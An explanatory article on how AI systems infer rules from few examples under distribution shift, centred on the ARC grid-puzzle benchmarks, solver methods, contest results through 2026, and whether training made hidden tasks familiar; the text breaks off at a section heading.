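# Testing how AI systems reason from few examples when conditions change

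## What does it mean to reason from few examples under distribution shift?

Reasoning from few examples means inferring a general rule from a handful of worked cases and applying it to a new one. Researchers call the worked cases demonstrations, and each pairs an input with its correct output. The new case, called the test query, is an input whose output the solver must supply. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it is tested on. For example, a system that learned to add two-digit numbers faces a shift when it is tested on five-digit ones. The best-known tests that combine the two are the grid puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a family of tests by François Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation.

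These tests call for induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* starts from a dictionary definition, the inference of a general law from particular instances, and calls it too narrow. The caveat matters here because a solver can answer a query correctly without forming a rule that it could state. Unlike deduction, induction can also lead a solver to a wrong rule even when all the demonstrations are correct.

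### One puzzle, several rules

An example task uses a row of three cells. Each cell holds a number from 0 to 9, where 0 means the cell is empty and the other numbers stand for colours. In the two demonstrations, [3,0,0] becomes [3,3,3] and [5,0,0] becomes [5,5,5]. The test query is [0,4,0].

In both demonstrations the colour is in the first cell, so "fill the row with the non-zero colour" and "copy the first cell into every cell" fit equally well. The two rules give different outputs only when the first cell is empty, as in [0,4,0]. Many readers will settle on the fill rule and answer [4,4,4], but the copy rule gives [0,0,0].

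Other rules also fit both demonstrations. "Fill the row if the colour is odd, empty it if the colour is even" gives [0,0,0] for the query [0,4,0]. "Fill with the largest number" and "fill with the sum of the cells" both give [4,4,4], so a correct answer excludes the copy rule but doesn't show which of the remaining rules the solver used. A row such as [2,4,0] would separate the largest number, which gives [4,4,4], from the sum, which gives [6,6,6].

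Two examples settle little, as a count of the possible rules shows. There are 10³ = 1,000 possible rows, and a rule in the widest sense assigns one output row to each of them. The demonstrations fix the output for two inputs and leave 998 free, so 1,000⁹⁹⁸ rules remain. The demonstrations alone favour no answer to the query, because exactly 1,000⁹⁹⁷ of these rules give [4,4,4], and exactly as many give [0,0,0], [7,1,2] or any other row.

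Philosophers call this underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopper who spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. The total rules out six oranges, but the shopper could have bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. The same entry cites Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", in which our evidence supports generalisations quite unlike the ones we usually draw, with very different consequences for future cases. The odd-and-even rule above is a small example of this problem.

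So something besides the evidence has to determine which rule a system chooses, which is called inductive bias in machine learning. The essay *Inductive Bias*, following Tom Mitchell's textbook, defines it as the assumptions one must add to the data for a system's outputs to follow deductively. In the puzzle, if the rule treats all positions alike and all non-zero colours alike, then [3,0,0] → [3,3,3] implies [4,0,0] → [4,4,4] by a change of colour, and then [0,4,0] → [4,4,4] by a change of position. If every output cell instead copies some fixed input cell, then all three must copy the first, because only the first cell of [3,0,0] holds a 3. The answer to the query [0,4,0] is then [0,0,0]. Both arguments are valid and need only one demonstration, but their answers differ because their assumptions do.

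People bring such assumptions too. *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (2019) gave participants problems whose examples did not determine the answer, and found strong evidence of shared biases. One was mutual exclusivity, the expectation that a new word names something that has no name yet. This bias was robust but not rigid, and its strength varied with context.

A test designer who marks [0,0,0] as wrong is therefore partly grading the solver's assumptions. ARC's designers try to state the assumptions their tasks rely on. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists the only required knowledge as the basic ideas about objects, shapes and small numbers that children acquire very early, typically before the age of four. A designer can also add a demonstration that fits only one of the possible rules, such as [0,7,0] → [7,7,7]. *Can Input Attributions Explain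 Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) uses tasks of almost this form, in which nearly every example fits both "pick the character in a certain position" and "pick the character that differs from the rest", and a single "aha example" shows which rule is correct. Ambiguity can also be accidental. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) reviewed the ARC-style puzzles that their software had generated and corrected the 6.2% that had either an inconsistent rule or ambiguous demonstrations. They also set ten queries per rule, because a solver with the wrong rule may pass one query by luck but will rarely pass all ten.

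### Learning from the prompt

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it outputs, and for most of the history of machine learning, teaching a model a new skill meant changing those weights. With in-context learning, the user instead writes demonstrations into the prompt, and the model applies their pattern to the query with no change to its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, established the terms "zero-shot" for a prompt with only an instruction, "one-shot" for a prompt with one demonstration, and "few-shot" for a prompt with as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100 at the time.

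Most language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to compare each position in the text with others and retrieve information from those that match. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced how a fixed network, in this case a very small transformer, picks up a rule. They trained it on sequences of ten symbols from a fixed set of random sources. Each source had its own table of probabilities for the next symbol, which depended only on the current one. The network then had to predict the next symbol of a fresh sequence.

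The network could predict the next symbol in two ways. When the training set held few sources, the network stored their tables in its weights. It used the sequence in the prompt to identify the source, then retrieved the matching table, so it failed on sources outside the training set. With enough sources, it instead formed a circuit called an induction head. One layer records, for each symbol, the symbol before it. The next layer finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and counts what followed them. This also works for sources that were not in the training set. With an intermediate number of sources, the network first learned the general method, then gradually returned to memorised tables as training continued. Both methods predict well on familiar sources, so only tests on unfamiliar ones can show which method the network is using.

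Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, describe the effect of a prompt algebraically. Let *a* be the output of an attention layer for the query alone, and *a* + *d* its output when the demonstrations are present. The next layer multiplies this by a weight matrix *W*. Define a change to that matrix,

Δ*W* = (*W d*) *a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖².

Then (*W* + Δ*W*) *a* = *W a* + *W d* = *W*(*a* + *d*). The network with demonstrations gives the same output that a network with weights *W* + Δ*W* would give without them. This change in weights is mathematically equivalent to what the prompt does, but no computer carries it out. The identity holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random ones a network has before training, so it cannot explain why a trained model finds the fill rule and an untrained one produces nonsense.

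A right answer also doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the demonstrations. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones and found that twelve models of the time, including GPT-3, did barely worse on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples mostly showed which labels were possible, what the inputs looked like and what format to use. The tasks were familiar enough that a model could do them from prior knowledge. A puzzle with an invented rule prevents this, provided the rule really is new to the model.

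Several related terms recur throughout the field. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, so it can propose the copy rule, check it and try another. Test-time training does change the weights, by updating them on the demonstrations of the task under test. Developers often add altered copies of the demonstrations, and the choice of copies is itself an inductive bias. Adding [0,3,0] → [3,3,3], for example, assumes that the copy rule is wrong. A harness is the software around a model that sets what it sees, what it remembers and which tools it may use. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines an agent as a model and a harness together, so a score applies to the pair. A harness that runs each proposed rule as code against both demonstrations can catch mistakes that the model alone would have submitted.

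### Four kinds of shift

A distribution is a process that generates cases, along with the probability of each. A test case is in-distribution if the process behind the training data could readily have produced it, and out-of-distribution if that process would rarely or never produce it. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) that for decades, language researchers randomly split one pool of data into a training set and a test set, which guaranteed that the test was in-distribution. Models reached human-level scores on such splits but failed on data from other topics or on longer sentences.

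In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) measure the gap between the training and test distributions by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of cases. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no cases in common. They prove that if the loss on a single case never exceeds *B*, then with high probability the expected test loss is at most the average training loss, plus 2*B* times the distance, plus a term that shrinks as training data grow. At distance 1, when the test cases lie wholly outside the training distribution, this bound is at least 2*B*. It then gives no information, because the loss is already assumed never to exceed *B*, and the outcome again depends on inductive bias.

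For a language model, a shift can be relative to the examples in the prompt or to the training data. The row [0,4,0] differs from the two demonstrations in the prompt, but the training data may have included thousands of similar rows. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) therefore applies the idea of shift to whole tasks. A model trains on tasks from one part of a space of tasks, then has to learn a task from outside that part from its prompt.

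Suppose a model has trained on the fill rule, always with three cells and the colour first. Four changes to this setup each test something different.

*New inputs under the same rule.* The correct output for the query [0,4,0] is still [4,4,4]. Hupkes and colleagues call this covariate shift because the inputs change but the correct output for any given input does not. A model that has learned the copy rule would have answered every query correctly up to this point.

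In one kind of shift, the inputs become larger or longer. For example, the query [6,0,0,0,0,0,0] calls for seven sixes. The copy rule and the fill rule both produce this answer, but a model that learned to write a colour three times fails. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) isolates this shift by keeping a rule and changing only the size of the grid.

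*New combinations of known operations.* A second operation could be "empty the last cell". Filling and then emptying turns [4,0,0] into [4,4,0], while emptying and then filling gives [4,4,4]. Two operations allow four sequences of length two. A model might train on three of them and see "fill, then empty" only in the test. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) describes the general form, in which training uses a subset Ω of all sequences of *k* operations and the test uses only sequences outside Ω.

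The rule can also be *wholly new*. The demonstrations are now [3,0,0] → [0,0,3] and [5,5,0] → [0,5,5], and the query is [0,4,1]. The rule mirrors the row, so the answer is [1,4,0], and knowledge about filling does not help.

Whether a problem requires a new rule or only a new combination of familiar operations depends on which operations count as basic. A model that had practised swapping two cells could mirror a row of three in one familiar step, by swapping the outer two. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, regard this as a basic obstacle to measurement, because most problems can be broken down in several ways and a model may have memorised some of the pieces.

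### When nobody outside knows the training data

We can call a query out-of-distribution only if we know the training distribution. Developers train leading language models on vast amounts of text that outsiders cannot inspect, and there is no agreed way to measure how far a puzzle is from that text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can then look robust because a benchmark resembles its training data. The same model can still fail when the goal or a hidden assumption changes.

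The simplest form of the problem is contamination, where a model's training data contains test tasks or close variants of them. A common check is to look for runs of text that appear in both the training data and the test. *Tmax* (2026), for example, flags a training task if any 13 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) also occur in a test task. This check requires access to the training text, and it misses close variants. A puzzle with new colours and moved cells may share no long run of text with the original, even though the rule is the same.

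A type of puzzle can also become familiar to a model without any hidden tasks leaking. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's report on the third version of its test, describes how this can happen. A developer has a model invent and solve puzzles like the public ones, keeps the solutions that a program can verify, trains on the reasoning behind them, and repeats the cycle up to millions of tasks. A hidden puzzle of the same type may then be new but still lie well inside the training distribution. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with ARC's first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's own code for matching numbers to colours in its written reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This is good evidence that the model was exposed to ARC material, but much of that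 material is public, so it doesn't show that hidden tasks had leaked. The foundation accepts that it cannot measure how much the exposure helps.

Researchers have three partial remedies. One is to write new tasks and keep them hidden until the test. This prevents a system from copying answers it has already seen, but the new tasks may still resemble ones it trained on. For this reason, the ARC Prize Foundation deliberately made the hidden tasks in the third version of its ARC-AGI benchmark unlike the public ones.

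They can also use a task generator, a program that produces new puzzles on demand. In the generators that Nishat and colleagues use, one function samples an input grid, another applies the rule, and a third assembles the demonstrations and the query and rejects invalid or ambiguous sets. Other generators start from causal models, which specify which variables determine which others. Koplow and colleagues generate random logical formulas from a space so large that any given formula is extremely unlikely to appear in a model's training data. But new items can still follow a familiar rule, and once a generator is public, developers can train on its output.

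The strictest remedy is to train a model from scratch on data that the experimenter controls. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a collection of simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so any story with a typo is out-of-distribution for the model. Zhao and colleagues use strings of letters and two operations on them, so they know exactly which sequences of operations each model was trained on. However, such models are less realistic. Those that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch have between 62,000 and 3 billion weights and were trained only on letter strings, so they may lack inductive biases that a commercial model acquires from a large share of the world's text.

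## What do ARC's static grid puzzles measure, and how were they solved?

ARC tries to avoid the problem of unknown training data by using new tasks that its designers keep hidden. François Chollet published the first version with a definition of intelligence, and designed the puzzles to test intelligence in that sense.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much it practised and how far the test differs from what it practised. A program may play excellent chess because its developers built in chess knowledge or because it practised on millions of games. Either way, we learn little about how it would cope with an unfamiliar game. Chollet therefore asks how little knowledge and practice a system needs to reach a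 given level of skill.

The formula uses program length as a measure of information. Let *H*(*s*) be the length of the shortest program that outputs a string *s*, and *H*(*s* | *t*) the length of the shortest program that outputs *s* when it receives *t* as input. For a particular task, *S* is the shortest program that solves it well enough, and *A* is the system before it has seen any training example. Programs are strings too, so we can ask how much of *S* the system already contains. Chollet calls this share the system's priors:

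*P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)] / *H*(*S*).

Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. If *A*ₜ is the system at step *t* and *d*ₜ is the data it receives at that step, then

*E* = Σₜ [*H*(*S* | *A*ₜ) − *H*(*S* | *A*ₜ, *d*ₜ)] / *H*(*S*).

Noise and repetition of what the system has already learned add nothing to this sum. If a fast learner learns what it needs in ten steps and a slow learner takes 100, all 100 count as experience for the slow learner.

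Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when we have both the initial system and *F*, the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples:

GD = *H*(*S* | *F*, *A*) / *H*(*S*).

In the row puzzle where [3,0,0] becomes [3,3,3], the shortest program that fits the demonstrations might copy the first cell, while the query requires the fill rule. Generalisation difficulty (GD) would then measure how much code it takes to turn the copy program into a fill program. Chollet describes GD as the fraction that *F* and *A* explain, but his formula gives the fraction they leave unexplained. The formula is the one to trust because the paper assigns zero difficulty to a task when the simplest program that fits the training examples also passes the test.

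Intelligence is then an average over all tasks *T* in the chosen range:

*I* = Avg over *T* of [ω θ Σ *p*(*C*) × GD / (*P* + *E*)].

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value we place on solving it. The sum runs over the training sequences *C* that lead the system to a solution, each weighted by its probability *p*(*C*), so a system that solves the task only after unlikely training sequences gets a lower value.

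Suppose the shortest solution to a puzzle is 100 bits long. One system starts with 20 of those bits, gains 50 from the demonstrations, and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.4. Its ratio is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.57. Another system has practised on thousands of similar puzzles, so it starts with 90 bits, gains 5, and faces a difficulty of only 0.05. Its ratio is 0.05 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.05. Both systems solve the puzzle, but the first scores about eleven times higher under the formula.

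Nobody can calculate *I* exactly, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every string. Chollet offers the definition as a guide to building tests and accepts that other definitions may be valid. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that the broad everyday concept reduces to it.

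ARC measures only one term in the formula, skill, as the share of unseen puzzles that a system solves. Its design is meant to control the other terms. The few demonstrations limit experience of each task, the designers list the priors they assume, and they try to keep generalisation difficulty high by giving every task its own rule. But ARC doesn't measure how much a particular system knew or had practised before the test, so the two systems in the example would receive the same mark. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task as a measure of efficiency, but this is the cost of running the system, which can be low even if its developers trained it on a million puzzles.

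### The puzzles and the test sets

A task in the original set has 3.3 demonstrations on average and usually one test query. Inputs and outputs are grids from 1 × 1 to 30 × 30 cells, in up to ten colours, which a program receives as digits. The solver has to choose the size of the output grid and fill in every cell. Only an exact match counts, so a 20 × 20 answer with 399 correct cells scores zero. Random guessing is very unlikely to work, because even a 3 × 3 grid can be filled in a billion ways. Chollet originally allowed three attempts per query to make up for slight ambiguities and accidental mistakes, but the ARC Prize contests allow two.

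ARC's priors come from a theory in developmental psychology that people share a small stock of innate "core knowledge". Chollet lists four kinds. The first is that objects hold together, persist when something covers them and affect each other by contact. The second is that some objects act towards goals, like a line that turns at obstacles on its way to a target. The third is the ability to count, compare, add and subtract numbers up to about ten. The fourth is basic geometry, which covers symmetry, rotation, scaling, and being inside or outside a shape. The tasks use no language or pictures of real things. Psychologists have not settled the exact list of innate priors, as Chollet acknowledges, so whether ARC puts people and machines on an equal footing remains partly an open question.

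Most ARC tasks are handmade. If one program had generated them all, a developer could reverse-engineer that program and solve every task. Chollet also wanted tasks for which nobody could produce new training data at will, so that developers could not get a high score just by training a system on more examples.

The original ARC corpus had 400 training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 200 private ones. ARC-AGI-2, which followed in 2025, kept the format but made the rules harder. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, list four properties that the designers built into its tasks. Several rules may act at once and interact. A task may take several steps, each depending on the one before. Whether a rule applies may depend on a cue in the grid. A task may also define its own symbols, for example with a legend that pairs each shape with a colour. Each task that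 the designers kept was solved by at least two members of the public.

Besides its training tasks, ARC-AGI-2 has three test sets of 120 tasks each. Anyone can download the public evaluation set. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the semi-private set for the running leaderboard and to test commercial models, which means sending the tasks to the companies' servers, where they could leak. The private set decides the contest. Entrants submit software that must process all 240 semi-private and private tasks in twelve hours on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors with no internet connection, which allows an average of three minutes per task if all four processors work on one task at a time.

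### How solvers work

Chollet expected a solution to come from program search. A researcher first writes a small programming language whose commands express core knowledge, such as "find the largest object" or "reflect". For each task, the solver combines commands into candidate programs, runs them on the demonstration inputs and keeps those that reproduce the outputs. It then ranks the remaining programs, for instance by length, and applies the best ones to the query. In the row puzzle, both the copy program and the fill program would reproduce the outputs, so the solver would have to use the ranking to select between them.

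The difficulty is the number of candidate programs. Nguyen and Trinh wrote a puzzle-generating language in which each program selects an object, transforms its shape and draws the result. The language has 50 ways to select, 48 to transform, 27 to draw and two definitions of when cells are connected, which makes 129,600 possible programs. Allowing one or two further operations on the shape raises the number to 88.4 million.

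A search therefore needs good guesses about where to look. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), wrote these guesses by hand. Their system has no neural network and evolves programs that compress the demonstrations well, guided by pattern-matchers based on core knowledge. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, using 30 seconds of CPU time on each. Other researchers used a language model to generate the guesses. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had GPT-4o write many Python programs for each task and kept those that reproduced the demonstrations.

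With *test-time training*, no one writes a program at all. The rule ends up in a network's weights. The team NVARC won the 2025 contest this way, with a network that outputs the answer grid one cell at a time. Its developers first trained it on 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic. Nguyen and Trinh describe what the released version then does with each new task:

1. It attaches a fresh set of extra weights to the network and trains them on 128 altered copies of the demonstrations. The copies combine eight rotations and reflections with 16 ways of swapping the colours.
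2. It produces 16 altered views of the query in the same manner.
3. For each view, it writes out possible answers cell by cell and abandons any whose probability falls to 0.2 or below. Probabilities sum to one, so at most four answers per view can survive.
4. It converts the survivors back to the original orientation and colours, then calculates how probable the network makes each of them in eight new views.
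5. It ranks the answers by how many searches found them and by their average score in the new views, and submits the top two.

The method assumes that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours throughout leaves it the same puzzle. A correct answer should therefore come up in most of these versions, while an answer that depends on how the puzzle happens to be laid out should come up in only a few. In a small check, test-time training raised the network's score from 2 to 6 on 30 synthetic puzzles it had not trained on, and from 2 to 3 on 18 public evaluation inputs. Case and Danger combined their symbolic search with NVARC and reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC's released network alone averaged 28.96% over Nguyen and Trinh's four runs, so the symbolic search adds perhaps two or three points.

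NVARC starts from a pretrained language model, but small networks trained from scratch can also do well. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has only 7 million weights. It keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, which are numbers rather than words. The network updates the notes several times, using the puzzle, the draft and the previous notes, then uses the new notes to revise the draft. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times, so it can correct mistakes in earlier drafts. Every step uses the same weights. Chollet and colleagues report that TRM solves 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2.

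VARC treats the grid as a picture. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, describe it as a vision transformer, a network that applies attention to patches of an image, combined with a separate vector meant to encode each task's rule. They used a variant that freezes the network and adjusts only this vector, so learning a new rule means finding it among the rules the network already represents. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, also gives each puzzle its own learned vector. He trains a small transformer for an hour and a half on one graphics card, using the training puzzles and the evaluation puzzles with their test answers hidden. The system scores 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

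CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 weights and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve. It spends about 20 minutes searching for the shortest description of that puzzle. A description that includes the puzzle's rule is shorter because it doesn't have to list the outputs cell by cell. This method solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Chollet's 2019 paper argued that finding the simplest program that fits the examples would be enough only for tasks with zero generalisation difficulty. Which program is simplest depends on the language used to describe it, and Liao and Gu chose a network whose structure suits grids. Even so, CompressARC's success suggests that a fair share of ARC-AGI-1 tasks demanded less generalisation than Chollet intended.

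A *refinement loop* proposes a solution, tests it on the demonstrations and uses the errors to improve it. ARC Prize (2025) called 2025 the year of the refinement loop. In Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, the solutions are instructions in English. Grok-4 first writes 30 sets of instructions for a task. If none of them works on every demonstration, Grok-4 revises each of the five best separately. If that fails too, the system puts the five best into one prompt and asks for five new versions that combine their strengths, for a maximum of 40 attempts.

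The company Poetiq built a similar loop around code. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* explains that the model writes a program for the task, and the system runs it, checks the result and has the model fix any errors. The system then combines several independent runs. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the loop raised the score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq conceded to a critic that this solver was specialised for ARC, but said the system behind it was general.

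Reasoning models run this kind of loop in their own text, and its length varies enormously. Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro solved one task with 96 tokens of reasoning, while the more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same task. Because all these loops check proposals against the demonstrations, they can accept a wrong rule that fits the demonstrations. In the row puzzle, the copy rule passes that check but fails the query.

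### Coding agents on four graphics cards

By 2026, developers had combined program search and refinement in *coding agents*, language models that write files, run programs and use the results to decide what to do next. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such system in the contest. Several agents work on a task independently, each writing and testing transformation programs in its own workspace. A refiner agent then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers. Because the agents work independently, an early wrong idea is less likely to spread to every attempt.

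Much of the effort went into fitting the model into the available memory. The agents use Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model that Frieder lists at 176 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, it would fill 352 gigabytes, but the four L4 graphics cards have 96 gigabytes in total. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that each layer contains many small networks, only a few of which run for each token. Frieder removed some of these experts, stored the rest at three bits per weight, and trained the compressed model to imitate the original. The system also moves part of the model's record of the preceding text from the graphics cards to the computer's main memory. To speed up writing, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one checks them. One submission used weights that Frieder had trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

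The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this to many complementary choices rather than to any single component, hence the title.

Nguyen and Trinh's experiments under the same limits support the same conclusion. They used a smaller reasoning model, Qwen3.8-27B, which could generate about 62,000 tokens per query within the twelve hours, enough for one long attempt at each query but not two. Their software started a long first attempt at every query before any second attempt and cut off thinking at a fixed limit. After each answer, the model wrote a Python program as a check. The score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, and most of the gain came from this procedure rather than from further training. The final score was close to the 42.36% that the ARC Prize Foundation had measured for the original version of the model with no time limit.

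### From 33% to 91%

In 2019, Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to approach ARC. Progress was still slow in 2024, but ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's contest. Scores were lower on ARC-AGI-2, where NVARC won in 2025 with 24.03% on the private set, at about $0.20 per task.

The foundation released the 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the private set. Four teams passed the 85% Grand Prize threshold with open-source solutions that run offline. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that the score came from hidden tasks and earned Chen the prize. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter network, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on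 the public leaderboard.

The following scores come from hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks under the contest's limits on hardware and time. The public leaderboard uses the semi-private set.

| System | Hidden set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, winner in 2025 | private | 24.03% |
| NVARC's network with further training on real ARC tasks (Nguyen and Trinh) | semi-private | 33.06% (mean of five runs) |
| 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch | semi-private | 35.69% |
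| Qwen3.8-27B with program checks (Nguyen and Trinh) | semi-private | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with a program-checking tool (Nguyen and Trinh) | semi-private | 56.67% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as a group of coding agents (Frieder) | semi-private | 87.22% |
| Fields Model, winner in 2026 | private | 91.25% |

Small differences between scores in this table mean little. With 120 tasks, a score near 90% has a standard error of about 2.6 points from the choice of tasks. Teams can also submit repeatedly and keep whatever does best on the semi-private tasks, which tends to inflate leaderboard scores. Nguyen and Trinh alone report 189 runs. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain the 67-point rise on the private set in one year.

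### Did training make the hidden tasks familiar?

The main objection to these scores is that developers found a way to practise after all. A program called re-arc generates unlimited new examples of the 400 rules in the original training set. Two other systems, BARC and NVARC, used language models to write new puzzles with new rules. A system that has practised a hidden task's rule only has to recognise it, but Chollet wanted to test whether the system could work the rule out. In the formula, most of the solution then counts as part of the priors.

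Chollet and colleagues believe that this has happened to both static versions of ARC, even though the test tasks were hidden. They think that present models, unlike people, reason well only in domains their training data cover. In their view, a refinement loop doesn't remove this limit, because the underlying model must still know enough about the domain to propose something useful.

Their direct evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code unprompted, writing "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid". A model that assigned two of ARC's ten colours to 3 and 6 at random would get both right once in 90 tries, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But knowing the colour names doesn't help solve the puzzle, because its rule works equally well whatever the digits are called. The model's use of the code therefore doesn't show whether it had seen a similar rule.

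A better way to estimate the effect is to compare public tasks with new ones. Beger and colleagues wrote 50 new ARC-style tasks by hand, called P-ARC, and gave five leading models both these and the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Scores fell sharply:

| Model | Public ARC-AGI-1 tasks | New P-ARC tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 31.0% |
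| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 24.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 17.0% |

The developers of Claude Opus 4.6 and of o3, a predecessor of GPT-5.4, reportedly trained those models on the public tasks, and Beger and colleagues think that others probably did too. However, the new tasks are also harder. Beger and colleagues place their difficulty between that of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, based on an informal check in which two or three team members tried each task. They also ran most models at low reasoning effort. The drop in scores therefore reflects both the models' familiarity with the public tasks and the difficulty of the new ones, and nobody has separated the two effects. Claude and Gemini scored almost the same on the public tasks but 19 points apart on the new ones. Gemini may have relied more on familiarity, but Claude also used roughly twice as many tokens on the new tasks.

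Nguyen and Trinh tested the objection by adding practice and measuring its effect on scores. They generated 95,993 synthetic puzzles from 12,000 rules, and checked that the rules behaved differently from one another and that twelve simple shortcuts, such as copying a demonstration's output, could not solve any of the puzzles. Training on these puzzles did not improve the NVARC network's score on hidden tasks. Training on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks raised the average score from 28.96% to 31.72%, and better use of the hardware raised it further to 33.06%.

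So practice on grid puzzles in general is not enough. The synthetic puzzles looked quite different from ARC's, with larger grids, six colours in every input, and outputs that were usually much smaller than the inputs. Practice on real ARC tasks helped a little, which fits the worry that the hidden tasks resemble the public ones. The gain was small partly because NVARC's developers had already trained the network on a large collection of puzzles. The experiment therefore measures what further practice adds, and does not show how the network would have done without any practice.

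Nguyen and Trinh trained versions of Qwen3.8-27B for ARC, and these models did much worse on the synthetic puzzles than on ARC's own. With the same limit on thinking, the models solved 3 to 5 of 30 synthetic tasks (10% to 17%), compared with 30% to 33% of the public evaluation queries. We would expect this if the models' skill were partly specific to ARC, but the synthetic puzzles are also longer, and nobody has tested whether people can solve them.

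The winners of the 2026 contest could hardly have looked up the answers, because the foundation has never published the private tasks or sent them to a company's server, and the entries ran offline. The teams also couldn't have tuned their systems to these tasks by trial and error, since the leaderboard showed only semi-private scores. Even a system that had practised every rule would have to identify the right one from a few demonstrations, then apply it to a new grid without getting a single cell wrong. Chen's system scored 91.25%, which means it does this reliably with rules that have several interacting parts.

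Familiarity also can't be the whole explanation for the differences between systems. Nguyen and Trinh and Frieder started from the same open model and had the same hardware, but their scores are 30 points apart. The original model's training data was the same in both cases, so the gap must come from how each system searches and checks, how well each team compressed the model, and any further training. Thinking time matters too. The foundation measured Qwen3.8-27B at 22.8% with low reasoning effort and 42.4% with the highest setting. If the model simply recognised familiar rules, it is hard to see why longer reasoning would nearly double its score. These results are still compatible with the objection if practice supplies the pieces of a solution and reasoning only puts them together.

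Systems built from scratch give some idea of how far one can get without practice. CompressARC, which is trained on no puzzle except the one it is solving, scores 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the winning scores are much higher. The network with 76 million parameters solves a third of the semi-private tasks without using a pretrained language model, but a network trained from scratch can still have trained on many puzzles. Case and Danger's symbolic search needs no training, but people who knew ARC wrote its pattern-matchers. Chollet's definition counts such knowledge among the system's priors, whether it comes from data or from a developer.

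Results on the private tasks cannot show how new the rules were to the systems that solved them. The same organisation designed the public and private tasks to the same specification, and entrants had years to study the public ones. A better test would run the winning systems, under the same time and hardware limits, on hidden tasks written by people who set out to use different ideas. P-ARC is a step towards such a test, but Beger and colleagues have published its tasks, so developers can train on them too.

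## Does an inferred rule still work when the inputs change?

Most ARC tasks have a single test query, which a system with the wrong rule may pass by luck. To find out whether a system's rule works on other inputs, we need many queries for the same task. Writing them by hand takes too long, so researchers write programs that generate them.

### How a generator builds a rule

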